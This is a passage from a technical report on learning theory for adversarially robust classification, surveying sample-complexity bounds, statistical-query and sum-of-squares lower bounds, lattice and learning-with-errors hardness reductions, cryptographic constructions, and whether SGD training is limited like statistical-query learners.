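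$$\log N \;\le\; O\!\left(W\,\ell\,\log\frac{dB}{\delta'}\right).$$

This bound depends only logarithmically on the steepness of the generator. A generator can therefore be steep enough that the non-existence theorem of Fawzi and colleagues does not rule out a robust classifier, without the learner needing many more examples.

The bound on the number of examples is polynomial, but it can still be very large. For a million weights in ten layers, with B = 1, δ′ = 0.01 and the 150,528 dimensions of a small colour image, the product Wℓ·log(dB/δ′) is about 165 million. At a target loss of around 1%, the theorem's bound is then more than ten billion examples per class, even ignoring constants. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. So the theorem rules out an exponential need for data on such families, but it doesn't show that existing datasets are large enough.

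### When robustness does need more data

The √d gap that Schmidt and colleagues found for Gaussian clouds is compatible with all this. The general theorem gives a bound of order d for these clouds, because the family amounts to about 2^d possible distributions. Schmidt and colleagues reach √d with a learner that multiplies each example by its label of +1 or −1 and averages the results to get the weights of a linear classifier. Robust learning in their model therefore takes very little computation. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shows that about √d additional unlabelled examples can close the gap.

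*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes a similar gap for classes that a plane can separate. If the classes are barely far enough apart for the required radius, only one plane is perfectly robust, and the number of examples needed to find it grows with d. Many planes classify unperturbed points correctly, and wide-margin methods can find one with fewer examples.

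Schmidt and colleagues also found signs of a data shortage in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against attacks until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, even under attack. On new images, it classified 87% correctly without perturbation but only 47% under attack. This is consistent with the dataset being too small for that method, but it doesn't show that every method would need more data. In their second model, the number of examples needed depends on the classifier. The coordinates are all +1 or −1, and robust linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples than ordinary learning does, because the rounding removes any perturbation smaller than 1.

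Degwekar and colleagues take the 2018 theorem to show that the gap is never more than linear in the dimension. That holds if log|F| is of order d, but log|F| can be much larger. Lange and colleagues point to data drawn from an error-correcting code, which is a set of strings that all differ from each other in many places. In 1,000 dimensions, such a code can contain more than 2^188 strings of +1s and −1s, any two of which differ in at least 250 places and so lie more than 31 apart. However these strings are labelled, the rule "use the label of the nearest string in the code" has a robust radius of at least 15. But there are more than 2 to the power of 2^188 possible labellings, and a string the learner has not seen could have either label.

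Ordinary learning is just as hard on this task. Adding the label-revealing coordinate makes ordinary learning trivial, but robust learning at any radius above ρ still needs exponentially many examples. An exponential gap in the number of examples needed is therefore possible, but it requires a family with doubly exponentially many members, which no moderate number of parameters can describe. The case against the data explanation therefore assumes that natural data are simpler than this, as they would be if a generative network of reasonable size could produce them.

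### What changed between 2019 and 2026

Learning theorists usually measure the size of a class F of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is at most log₂|F| and can be finite even when F is infinite. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, and the learner can choose the classifier in F that makes the fewest errors on the sample.

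Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that the same strategy can fail for robust learning, even when the VC dimension is 1. A small version of their construction has 300 points, so far apart that their perturbations never overlap, and the correct label is always +1. For every choice of 100 of these points, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single spot near each of them and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same spot. The VC dimension is therefore 1, because labelling two spots in every possible way would require two classifiers that output −1 at the same one.

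If the data are uniform on 200 of the 300 points, one classifier is perfectly robust because all its bad spots are near the 100 points that never occur. A learner that has seen 100 examples can avoid classifiers with bad spots near those examples, but it can't tell which of the remaining points occur. When the 200 points are chosen at random, whichever classifier the learner picks will have, on average, at least 50 bad spots near points that do occur, so its average robust loss is at least 25%. For any fixed number of examples, there is a larger version in which that many are not enough. This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because log|F| is about 188 in the small version and grows in larger ones.

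A majority vote among any three classifiers in the class solves the problem. At most one classifier answers −1 at any point, so the vote is right everywhere. Montasser and colleagues proved that learners allowed to output such combinations succeed for every class of finite VC dimension, but their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in that dimension. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential.

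In August 2026, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* reduced the number of examples needed to a constant multiple of the VC dimension. This bound holds for a fixed target loss when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. The learner draws many random samples from its dataset, finds a classifier with the lowest robust loss on each, and takes a majority vote of these classifiers. Each one may err somewhere near almost every new point, but for most points, only a small share of them err at any one nearby location. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem, mentioned earlier and proved independently, gives the same rate and also covers classes with no perfectly robust classifier.

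Both results compare robust and ordinary learning within the same class, but robustness may require a richer class. On the code with the label-revealing coordinate, a threshold on one coordinate suffices for ordinary learning, while a class that contains all the robust classifiers has VC dimension at least 2^188. The 2026 theorems do not rule out this kind of gap.

These results also leave open how much computing time is needed. Montasser's learner may need to take a vote over a number of classifiers exponential in the VC dimension. He proved that for some classes, no learner that relies on the same minimisation step can succeed with fewer, however much data it has. For linear classifiers, a number proportional to the VC dimension is enough. If each minimisation is fast and the vote is small, robust learning is fast too. The hidden-subspace task needs only one minimisation and no vote, so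 the whole difficulty is finding the best of up to 2^d candidates without trying them one by one.

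## Whether algorithms outside the statistical-query model can solve it

A learner with access to individual examples can do more than take averages, and for some tasks this cuts the running time from exponential to a fraction of a second. The classic example is learning parities by Gaussian elimination. Repeating each bit turns parity into a robust learning task that Gaussian elimination can also solve quickly.

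### A robust task that Gaussian elimination solves

An illustrative task starts with 100 random bits, each written as +1 or −1 and copied 100 times. The resulting vector has 10,000 coordinates and a Euclidean length of exactly 100. The class is 0 if an unknown subset S of the 100 bits contains an even number of −1s, and 1 if it contains an odd number. As in the 2018 task, an extra coordinate reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy.

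Someone who knows S can ignore the extra coordinate, add up each block of 100 copies, take the sign of each sum and compute the parity. Every sum is 100 or −100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length t changes a sum by at most 10t, so an adversary needs a perturbation of length at least 10 to bring a sum to zero. The robust radius is therefore nearly 10, a tenth of the input's length. In the same dimension, the formula (log d)^0.49 from the conference version of the 2018 result gives a radius of about 3, ignoring constants.

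The copies carry no new information, so a query about the 10,000 coordinates is equivalent to a query about the 100 bits. By the earlier count for parities, a learner needs about 10²⁴ queries at a tolerance of 0.001. When each of n bits is copied n times, the dimension d is about n², the robust radius is nearly d^(1/4), and the number of queries grows exponentially in √d.

Yet a learner with ordinary access to the data needs little more than 100 examples. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, whose unknowns indicate which bits belong to S. A wrong subset satisfies each equation with probability 1/2. After 110 examples from the two classes, the chance that any wrong subset satisfies all the equations is at most about 2¹⁰⁰/2¹¹⁰, or one in a thousand. Gaussian elimination then finds S in about a million elementary steps.

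This task has all the properties that the 2018 theorem lists, yet a fast robust learner exists for it. A statistical-query lower bound alone, however strong, therefore does not prove that robust learning is computationally hard. Whether the hidden-subspace task is computationally hard depends on whether it has a similar shortcut.

Bubeck and colleagues knew about this exception. In 2018, the only problems known to have both an exponential statistical-query lower bound and a polynomial-time algorithm involved linear equations over finite fields, such as the integers modulo 2. Their task uses real numbers, and they wrote that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

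They also considered nearest neighbour classification, which does not rely on averages. It succeeds when a new point lies closer to training points of its own class. The squared distance to a training point is a polynomial of degree 2 in that point's coordinates, so its j-th power has degree 2j. Both classes match the Gaussian's averages for all polynomials of degree up to m, so this power has the same average for both classes when 2j is at most m. Distances to the two classes therefore have almost the same distribution, which suggests that nearest neighbour classification would need exponentially many examples.

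### Lattice reduction finds isolated points

Around the end of 2021, Diakonikolas and Kane found an algorithm for a real-valued problem of this kind. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022) found it independently in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*. The algorithm recovers a single hidden direction v when the law along v is supported on isolated points, as laws A and B are before smoothing.

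The simplest case is a law that takes only whole-number values, such as law A with its values ±1. Any d + 1 points in d-dimensional space satisfy a linear relation, and the learner can compute its coefficients from the data:

$$c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0.$$

Taking the component along v turns this into an equation between numbers,

$$c_1t_1 + c_2t_2 + \dots + c_{d+1}t_{d+1} = 0, \qquad t_i = v\cdot x_i.$$

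The learner knows every cᵢ but none of the tᵢ. The d + 1 unknowns are small whole numbers, and a single typical equation with real coefficients has essentially one solution in small whole numbers, up to a common factor. Once the learner has the tᵢ, the linear equations v·xᵢ = tᵢ determine v.

In two dimensions, suppose the data are x₁ = (0.2, 1.1), x₂ = (−1.64, −0.02) and x₃ = (1.16, 0.38). Then x₁ − 2x₂ − 3x₃ = 0, so t₁ − 2t₂ − 3t₃ = 0, where tᵢ = v·xᵢ. Of the eight ways to choose three signs, only (1, −1, 1) and its negative satisfy this equation. Solving v·x₁ = 1 and v·x₂ = −1 gives v = (0.6, 0.8), and the negative choice gives −v, which describes the same distribution.

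In 1,000 dimensions there are 2¹⁰⁰¹ sign patterns, far too many to try. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, avoids the search. It works on lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some fixed vectors, and LLL finds a short nonzero vector in it in polynomial time. The vector may be up to 2^O(d) times as long as the shortest one. To apply LLL, assign each list of whole numbers t the squared length

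$$\sum_i t_i^2 \;+\; K\Bigl(\sum_i c_it_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where K is an enormous constant. For the correct list the second term is zero, and for law A the first is only d + 1. A wrong list might have a small first term, but it almost certainly misses the equation by a little, and K magnifies the miss so much that LLL cannot mistake the list for a short vector.

The method needs only small changes to handle other isolated points. Law B's values are multiples of √3, so dividing by √3 makes them whole numbers. For a law on s known points, Diakonikolas and Kane write each v·xᵢ as a whole-number combination of the s points and use LLL to search for the coefficients.

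Zadik and colleagues' algorithm needs only d + 1 examples, and they proved that no method can reliably determine v exactly from d − 1. For law A in 1,000 dimensions, their algorithm reduced the number of examples required from roughly a million to 1,001.

The query bound holds even without smoothing, so lattice reduction outperforms every efficient statistical-query algorithm on these distributions, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on weaker assumptions. The exceptions now include a real-valued problem whose data come from the same family as the robust task. The 2018 argument that real-valued problems avoid such exceptions therefore no longer works in general, and the case for hardness has to rely on the smoothing.

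### Why smoothing stops the attack

If each v·xᵢ is only close to a whole number, the correct list satisfies the equation only up to an error comparable to the noise. LLL can return lists with entries as large as 2^O(d), and there are 2^O(d²) lists of that size. By chance, some of them come within 2^(−O(d²)) of satisfying the equation. The correct list is distinguishable from these only if the noise is even smaller.

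Diakonikolas and Kane improved on this by using 2d examples, which satisfy d independent linear relations instead of one. A wrong list would have to nearly satisfy all d at once, which is much less likely to happen by chance, so the algorithm tolerates noise of about 2^(−Ω(d)). They do not expect to do much better with this approach, because LLL can return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one.

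The robust task has far more noise. Its smoothing has a standard deviation of 1/m, where m is at most a small power of d. With m = 19 this is about 0.05, while in 10,000 dimensions 2^(−d) is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. Zadik and colleagues call their algorithm brittle because noise as small as one over a polynomial in d makes it fail.

Gaussian elimination has the same weakness. If 10% of the labels in a parity problem with 1,000 bits are wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶, and a single wrong equation usually ruins the solution.

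Both papers treat a single hidden direction. With k directions, each would give its own list of integers satisfying the relations, so an unsmoothed version of the robust task would probably be vulnerable too. Smoothing therefore appears essential for hardness against algorithms in general, even though the statistical-query bound holds without it.

### Evidence from lattice problems

The failure of one attack is weak evidence that others will fail. A reduction provides stronger evidence. It proves that any efficient algorithm for the task would also solve another problem that people believe to be hard. Here, that problem is learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The goal is to find a secret list s of whole numbers modulo q. Each sample consists of a random list a and the value of a·s modulo q, with a small error added. Gaussian elimination finds s if there are no errors.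 Regev showed that an efficient algorithm for the problem with errors would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems, such as finding the length of the shortest vector, even in the worst case. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on learning with errors being hard.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers by Gaussian data. A sample now consists of a standard Gaussian point y and the fractional part of

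$$z = \frac{v\cdot y}{h} + \text{a small error},$$

where v is a secret unit vector and h is a known spacing. Now keep only the samples for which this fractional part is close to 0. For these, v·y lies near a multiple of h, so the points form thin, equally spaced layers perpendicular to v and are Gaussian in all other directions. This is a hidden-direction distribution much like one class of the robust task, with evenly spaced layers instead of layers at the roots of a Hermite polynomial.

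Bruna and colleagues proved that telling such data from a Gaussian is as hard as solving worst-case lattice problems with a quantum algorithm, if the layer spacing h is at most about 1.25/√d. The result allows layers of width one over a polynomial in d, which is enough noise to defeat LLL. They present this as answering Bubeck and colleagues' question about hardness beyond statistical queries. But the 2018 layers are much further apart than 1/√d when d is large. If m is d^0.1, neighbouring points near zero are about d^(−0.05) apart, up to a constant.

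*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) closed most of this gap with a direct reduction from learning with errors. The reduction first adds a little noise to the whole numbers in the vector *a*, spreading them evenly over a continuous range, and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. It then replaces each one with a Gaussian number that has the same fractional part. Because the secret consists of whole numbers, this changes the inner product only by a whole number, which taking the fractional part removes. Finally, the reduction rescales the secret to length 1 and rotates it at random.

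The rescaling determines the spacing, because a shorter secret leads to wider layers. Gupte and colleagues therefore proved that learning with errors stays hard when the secret has few nonzero entries, each of them +1 or −1. In effect, they hide a small instance of the problem in a space of much higher dimension. How wide the layers can be depends on how hard the small instance is:

| Result | Assumption | Widest spacing covered, roughly |
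|---|---|---|
| Bruna and colleagues | Worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | 1/√d |
| Gupte and colleagues | Learning with errors takes more than polynomial time | d^(−c), for any constant c > 0 |
| Gupte and colleagues | Learning with errors takes nearly exponential time | 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), for any constant c > 0 |

The last row is close to the limit, because evenly spaced layers do not match the Gaussian's moments exactly. Bruna and colleagues give an algorithm that finds v from the covariance matrix in time exponential in 1/h². At a spacing of 1.25 standard deviations, the variance along v differs from 1 by about 2 parts in 10,000, which a learner can detect. At a spacing of 0.84, the difference is about 6 parts in 100 billion. The Hermite laws match the variance exactly, so the algorithm fails on them at any spacing.

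Together the two papers imply that a robust classification task is hard for every efficient algorithm, provided learning with errors is hard, though neither states this as a theorem. The task has k = d/2 hidden perpendicular directions. Along each one, points of class 0 lie near multiples of h, and points of class 1 lie near the midpoints between them. For a single direction, both classes can be built from samples of continuous learning with errors by keeping those with a fractional part near 0 for class 0 and those with a fractional part near 1/2 for class 1. If no efficient algorithm can tell continuous learning with errors samples from ones with random fractional parts, then none can tell either class from a Gaussian.

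Bruna and colleagues extend such hardness to many directions with a step-by-step argument. An algorithm that can tell k hidden directions from none must, for some i, tell i from i − 1. It can then solve the single-direction problem in d − i + 1 dimensions once i − 1 more hidden directions are added to the data. When k = d/2, that problem still has more than d/2 dimensions.

The two classes differ by about h/2 along each hidden direction, so the robust radius is of order h√k. This radius is constant at the spacing h used by Bruna and colleagues. If h is d^(−0.05), which the work of Gupte and colleagues allows, the radius is of order d^0.45, not far below the typical length √d. As before, adding the label-revealing coordinate makes ordinary learning easy.

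No such reduction is known for the 2018 task, whose layers lie at Hermite roots. Gupte and colleagues called proving hardness for that distribution against all algorithms "a tantalizing open problem." The difference in spacing seems unlikely to help a learner, because the Hermite distributions match the Gaussian's low moments better than evenly spaced layers do. But Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their 2024 paper on sum-of-squares algorithms that the reductions are tailored to particular mixtures of Gaussians, and suggest that learning with errors may be the wrong starting point for other distributions.

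A fast algorithm for learning with errors would eliminate all of this evidence. The query bound would still hold, because it requires no unproven assumption. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, with a machine-checked proof. This doesn't affect the query bound, which never relied on that hypothesis.

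### Bounds for other families of algorithms

Theorists have also proved unconditional bounds for families of algorithms outside the statistical-query model. One is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger convex optimisation problems. To find v, a sum-of-squares algorithm treats products of up to D coordinates of v as separate unknowns. It then constrains these unknowns so that, for every low-degree polynomial p, the average of p(v·x) over the examples is close to the average of p under A. A larger D makes the method stronger but slower, with a running time of roughly d^O(D).

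The 2024 sum-of-squares paper shows that if A matches m moments and meets some mild further conditions, sum-of-squares algorithms with fewer than about d^((m+1)/2) examples, up to a small loss in the exponent, cannot tell the data from a Gaussian unless their degree D is at least of order √(log d/log log d). This is consistent with the spectral algorithm that succeeds with slightly more than d^((m+1)/2) examples.

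The theorem requires m, the number of matched moments, to be at most a power of log d. The smoothed distributions in the robust task match many more moments than that, so they also match the first m, and the theorem applies with m set to any fixed power of log d. For one hidden direction, sum-of-squares algorithms of this size therefore need more than polynomially many examples.

Another family, low-degree tests, computes one polynomial of the whole dataset and compares it with a threshold. In the standard theory, such a test counts as successful only if the polynomial's average differs between Gaussian data and hidden-direction data by much more than its standard deviation. A polynomial can fail this criterion and still exceed the threshold far more often on one kind of data than on the other.

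In November 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the first substantial bound without this criterion. It covers every test that compares a low-degree polynomial with a threshold. If A matches m moments, with m even, and the dataset has fewer than about d^(m/4) examples, the probability that the test outputs "hidden direction" changes by at most 0.11 between the two cases. The polynomial's degree and m can each be as large as a small power of d, so the bound covers the number of moments that the robust task requires, although again only for one direction.

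The same paper found that the older models' predictions can be wrong. The bounds for statistical queries and low-degree tests suggest that a learner needs about d^(m/2) examples. For one distribution, however, a threshold test of degree about log d needs only d^(m/4), up to logarithmic factors. This halves the exponent, but the number of examples still grows faster than any polynomial in d if m grows with d.

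These bounds are not fully independent. According to the 2024 paper, its sum-of-squares bound also implies the low-degree bound and, through a known equivalence, the query bound. Gaussian elimination and lattice reduction also bypass the limits of all three models in the same way. For law A without smoothing, the low-degree bound is about d² examples and the sum-of-squares bound is about d^(3/2), yet lattice reduction with LLL needs only d + 1.

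Diakonikolas and Kane do not think LLL's success contradicts the low-degree conjecture, which is roughly that no efficient algorithm can solve problems that low-degree tests cannot. The conjecture concerns noisy versions of problems, and LLL solves only versions with almost no noise. But counterexamples from 2025 show that a general form of the conjecture fails even with noise. A low-degree bound for a smoothed task is therefore useful evidence of hardness, but it cannot replace a reduction.

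Matching moments do not always make a problem hard. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for learning mixtures of shifted copies of a known distribution. The algorithm estimates the averages of waves of many frequencies, then divides them by the corresponding averages for a single unshifted copy. This leaves a sum of pure waves whose frequencies reveal the shifts. For some mixtures, the algorithm runs in polynomial time even though any method based on low moments would need more than polynomially many examples.

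The division works only if the single-copy averages do not shrink too quickly as the frequency grows. At frequency 10, the average is about 0.02 for a Laplace distribution (with a sharp peak and heavier tails) and about 2 × 10⁻²² for a Gaussian, so any error in the estimate would be far larger than the Gaussian average. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore exclude Gaussians, but the smoothing in the robust task is Gaussian. Waves are bounded functions, so a learner that uses the data only to estimate their averages is a statistical-query learner. The 2018 bound therefore applies to it directly.

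### Tasks based on a cryptographic assumption

Another way to cover all efficient algorithms is to design the task around cryptography from the start. Bubeck and colleagues did this in November 2018 with a trapdoor generator, whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know a secret key.

They used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. Its key is two large primes p and q, each leaving remainder 3 when divided by 4, and N is their product. The seed gives a starting number that is a square modulo N. The generator repeatedly takes the square root modulo N that is itself a square, and outputs whether each new number is even or odd. With p = 7, q = 11 and the starting number 4, the next numbers are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output repeats odd, odd, even, even. Real keys are large enough to make such cycles extremely long.

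Class 0 consists of random strings, and class 1 consists of seeds followed by the generator's output. Each choice of N gives one pair of distributions. Someone who knows p and q can tell the classes apart by taking the square roots, recomputing the output from the seed and comparing. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which says that squares modulo N are hard to recognise without knowing the factors, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart given only N, even though the seed is visible. The obstacle is computation, because a number of examples proportional to the key's length contains enough information to identify the key. As before, a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

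Strings with a matching seed and output are so rare that the classes lie far apart, and a robust classifier exists with a radius proportional to √d. Knowing p and q does not make this classifier fast to run, because flipping one bit of the seed changes the recomputed output completely, and a genuine class-1 string then looks random. Bubeck and colleagues had believed that it did, and Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan pointed out the error to them.

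Degwekar and colleagues explain that a classifier with the key can handle a few flipped bits by trying every string that differs from its input in at most a fixed number of places. For 1,000 bits, three changes give about 166 million strings, and ten give more than 10²³. The fast classifier therefore withstands only a constant number of flipped bits. Whether a better one exists is connected to open questions in computational number theory.

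An error-correcting code repairs the construction by adding redundancy to each string, so that a decoder can recover the original even after an adversary changes a fixed share of the bits. If the strings in both classes are encoded, the classifier can decode its input to remove the perturbation and then check the result against the seed. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge the flaw and recommend this repair in the 2019 conference version.

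Degwekar and colleagues then replaced the number theory with a much weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography would be impossible without them. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function F, which depends on a secret key and which no efficient algorithm without the key can tell from a truly random function. The two classes are

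$$\text{class 0: } \text{Encode}\bigl(x,\,F(x)\bigr), \qquad \text{class 1: } \text{Encode}\bigl(x,\,1-F(x)\bigr),$$

where x is a random string, F(x) is a single bit, and an extra bit in front reveals the label. Someone with the key can decode the input, compute F(x) and compare, even after an adversary has flipped an eighth of all the bits. A learner without the key can read the extra bit, but an adversary can erase it. The learner would then have to predict F on a string it has never seen, which is no easier than guessing a coin toss.

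They also built a task based on parities. Class 0 consists of the words of a linear code, which are the sums modulo 2 of some fixed strings, and class 1 consists of the same words with every bit flipped. Ordinary learning is easy even without a bit that reveals the label, because unperturbed words satisfy exact linear equations that Gaussian elimination can find. An adversary that flips a few bits at random turns the problem into learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard.

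The designer of the code can build in a secret set of checks, each of which adds up only about √L of the L bits in a word. Each flipped bit affects few of these checks, so someone who knows them can classify correctly after up to about 0.1√L flips. The task based on pseudorandom functions tolerates more flips, a constant fraction of the bits, under a weaker assumption. In the task with secret checks, however, a polynomial-time learner can learn the unperturbed data well enough to generate fresh examples of both classes, but it still cannot classify perturbed examples better than chance.

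## What the lower bound says about gradient-based training

To train a neural network by gradient descent, one computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, moves the weights a small step against it, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Bubeck and colleagues count SGD among the algorithms that their bound covers. If they are right, no network trained this way can become robust on their task in a realistic time. Getting from the query bound to that conclusion takes three premises:

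1. A gradient step amounts to a manageable number of statistical queries.
2. The errors in a computed gradient hide the unknown directions as well as the oracle's errors do.
3. Practical training gets nothing from its examples except averages.

### Gradient steps and adversarial training as queries

As in convex optimisation, a learner can obtain the gradient with one query per weight at each step. A network with a billion weights that trains for a million steps therefore makes 10¹⁵ queries, or about 2⁵⁰. The loss has a different formula for each class, which doubles this count. Momentum, weight decay and learning-rate schedules only process earlier answers, so they need no more queries. If the derivatives on single examples lie between −A and A, the learner rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and undoing this multiplies the error by 2A.

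Adversarial training fits just as well. Before computing the gradient, it replaces each example x with x + z, where z is the worst perturbation of length at most ε that an attack can find. With weights w and label i, the gradient becomes

$$\text{the average of } \nabla_w\,\text{loss}\bigl(w;\;x+z(x,i,w),\;i\bigr).$$

The perturbation z depends only on the example, its label and the current weights, so the whole expression is still an average of a function of one example. Taking 50 attack steps per example does not increase the number of queries, because the statistical-query model does not limit the work needed to compute a query function. For the same reason, the argument also covers an ideal attack that always finds the worst perturbation. Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by their averages over the batch, complicates this a little because it makes z depend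 on the other examples. For large batches, those averages are close to averages over the distribution, which the learner can query first.

So the first premise holds, and the next step is to compare 2⁵⁰ with the bound of 2^(d^Ω(1)). The theorem does not specify the power of d. If the bound were exactly 2^(d^a), then for a colour image with 150,528 dimensions it would be 2³⁸⁸ at a = 1/2, about 2⁵³ at a = 1/3, and only about ten queries at a = 0.1. The theorem guarantees that some positive a works once d is large enough, but it does not establish whether 150,528 is large enough. Theorem 4.1 therefore does not give a training time for a particular image size.

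For a specific instance, though, we can calculate the bound using the sharper correlation bound from the earlier check of the 2018 method. This is a new calculation, not a published theorem. The instance has d = 150,528 and k = 100 hidden directions, with the laws on 10 and 11 points and a smoothing of δ = 0.0025. The counting argument for typical points gives a robust radius of just under 0.6. There are at least 10¹⁵⁹ subspaces whose overlaps are at most 0.25. The self-correlation α is about 10⁷⁵, and the correlation β between members is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a learner needs more than 10⁷⁰ queries. Although the radius is tiny compared with a typical input length of 388, 10¹⁵ queries are far too few to learn a classifier that is robust at that radius.

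### Rounding, sampling error and random noise

Computed gradients are never exact. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the main errors have roughly these sizes:

| Source of error | Size |
|---|---|
| Averaging over a batch of 256 examples | up to 0.03 |
| Rounding to the 16-bit format bfloat16 | up to 0.004 |
| Averaging over a million examples | up to 0.0005 |
| Rounding to a 32-bit number | up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
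| Rounding to a 64-bit number | up to 10⁻¹⁶ |

The tolerance in Theorem 4.1 is 2^(−d^Ω(γ)), which falls below every one of these once d is large enough. Even if real gradients are less accurate than the oracle's answers, real training need not fail. The oracle's errors can be adversarial and cancel the signal, but random noise leaves the signal in place, and averaging can recover it.

Random noise needs a separate argument, which Abbe and Sandon (2020) give in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. They study gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight at every step, and compare training on the true labels with training on labels chosen by coin tosses. If the two gradients would move the weights to points a distance Δ apart, the noise makes the outcomes hard to tell apart, because two such Gaussians with means Δ apart differ in total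 variation by at most Δ/(2σ). (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.) Adding up these bounds over all steps limits how different the final networks can be, and therefore how much the network trained on true labels can improve on the 50% accuracy of the one trained on coin tosses.

For parities of d bits, the resulting theorem shows that gradient descent on any network of polynomial size fails to reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−d/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(d/10) steps and the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−d/10). The theorem assumes that d is large and that neither the learning rate nor the derivatives exceed 2^(d/10). At d = 1,000, the minimum variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹⁵. Abbe and Sandon point out that noise this small on the labels would do no harm, since Gaussian elimination could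 round it away. Gradient descent fails because the signal in the averaged gradient is even smaller than the noise.

The same argument carries over to the hidden-subspace task. For any query with values between −1 and 1, take the squared gap between its average under a member of the family and its average under the Gaussian. The calculation behind the counting bound shows that the mean of this squared gap over the family is at most α/|U| + β. If a network has p weights, derivatives of size at most A, learning rate η and T training steps, then the total variation between training on the hidden-subspace data and training on pure Gaussian data is, on average over the family, at most

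$$\frac{\eta\,T A}{2\sigma}\sqrt{p\left(\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal U|}+\beta\right)}.$$

With the parameters of Theorem 4.1, both terms under the root are exponentially small in a power of d, so exponentially small Gaussian noise is enough to make any polynomial-size training run fail.

This makes the second premise hold for a gradient averaged over the whole distribution plus independent noise. In ordinary SGD, however, the noise is the difference between the gradient on a few examples and the gradient on the whole distribution. It therefore depends on those examples and carries information about them, which a learner might be able to use.

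### How SGD can read individual examples

The statistical-query model limits how much a learner can extract from any single example, but this limit does not apply to a gradient computed on a batch. For a model with a billion weights, the gradient consists of a billion numbers computed from the same few examples.

In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show that whether this matters depends on the batch size b and the precision of the gradient. They write the precision as ρ, but this report uses q because ρ already stands for the label-revealing coordinate. Every gradient entry lies between −1 and 1 and is rounded to a multiple of q.

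- If bq is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination.
- If bq² is above a constant times log(Tp/δ), where δ is the allowed loss in performance, T steps of SGD on p weights achieve nothing that Tp statistical queries of tolerance q/8 could not.

The cases between these two results remain open. The first result works because an average over a small batch can take only a few values. With four examples, the share that has some property is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so if the learner gets 0.27 with an error below 0.125, exactly one example has the property. To read out an example, the learner counts how many examples in a batch begin with 1 and how many with 0. It picks a first bit at random in proportion to these counts, then takes a fresh batch and does the same for the next bit among the examples that begin with the chosen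 one. As the chosen string grows, fewer examples match it. Once exactly one example in a batch matches, the learner reads its remaining bits from the other entries of the same gradient. Reading one example takes a number of batches proportional to d, on average.

Gradient descent can easily compute the answers to such queries. Suppose the network's output is 1 minus a weighted sum of query functions, and all the weights start at 0. The network then outputs 1 everywhere, so the squared loss is zero except on examples of class 0. The gradient with respect to each weight is, up to sign, the average of the corresponding query function over those examples. After one step of size 1, the weights equal the answers, and other parts of the network use them to compute the next queries.

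Taken at face value, the thresholds put ordinary training on the wrong side for the third premise:

| Rounding step q | SGD can imitate any learner at batch sizes below | SGD is no better than queries at batch sizes above roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) | 32 | 65,536 times a logarithm |
| 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) | 2.1 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ times a logarithm |

The comparison with actual number formats is rough, because floating-point numbers represent small values more finely than large ones. But with 32-bit gradients, every usual batch size falls in the range where imitation is possible. Training on the full dataset at every step doesn't restore the premise either. Imitation then needs a precision finer than 1/(8n) for n examples, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Such training is guaranteed to stay within the query model only if there are more examples than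 the number of weights times the number of steps, and real training runs have far fewer.

So the third premise is false as a general statement. Abbe and colleagues say, however, that their networks need a very particular starting point that "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice." A polynomial-size training run is itself an efficient algorithm that learns from examples, so SGD can never do more than the best such algorithm. A specially built network could solve the task with copied parity bits by simulating Gaussian elimination, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for the smoothed 2018 task. If that task is hard for all efficient algorithms, as Bubeck and colleagues believe, then it is hard for SGD at every batch size and precision.

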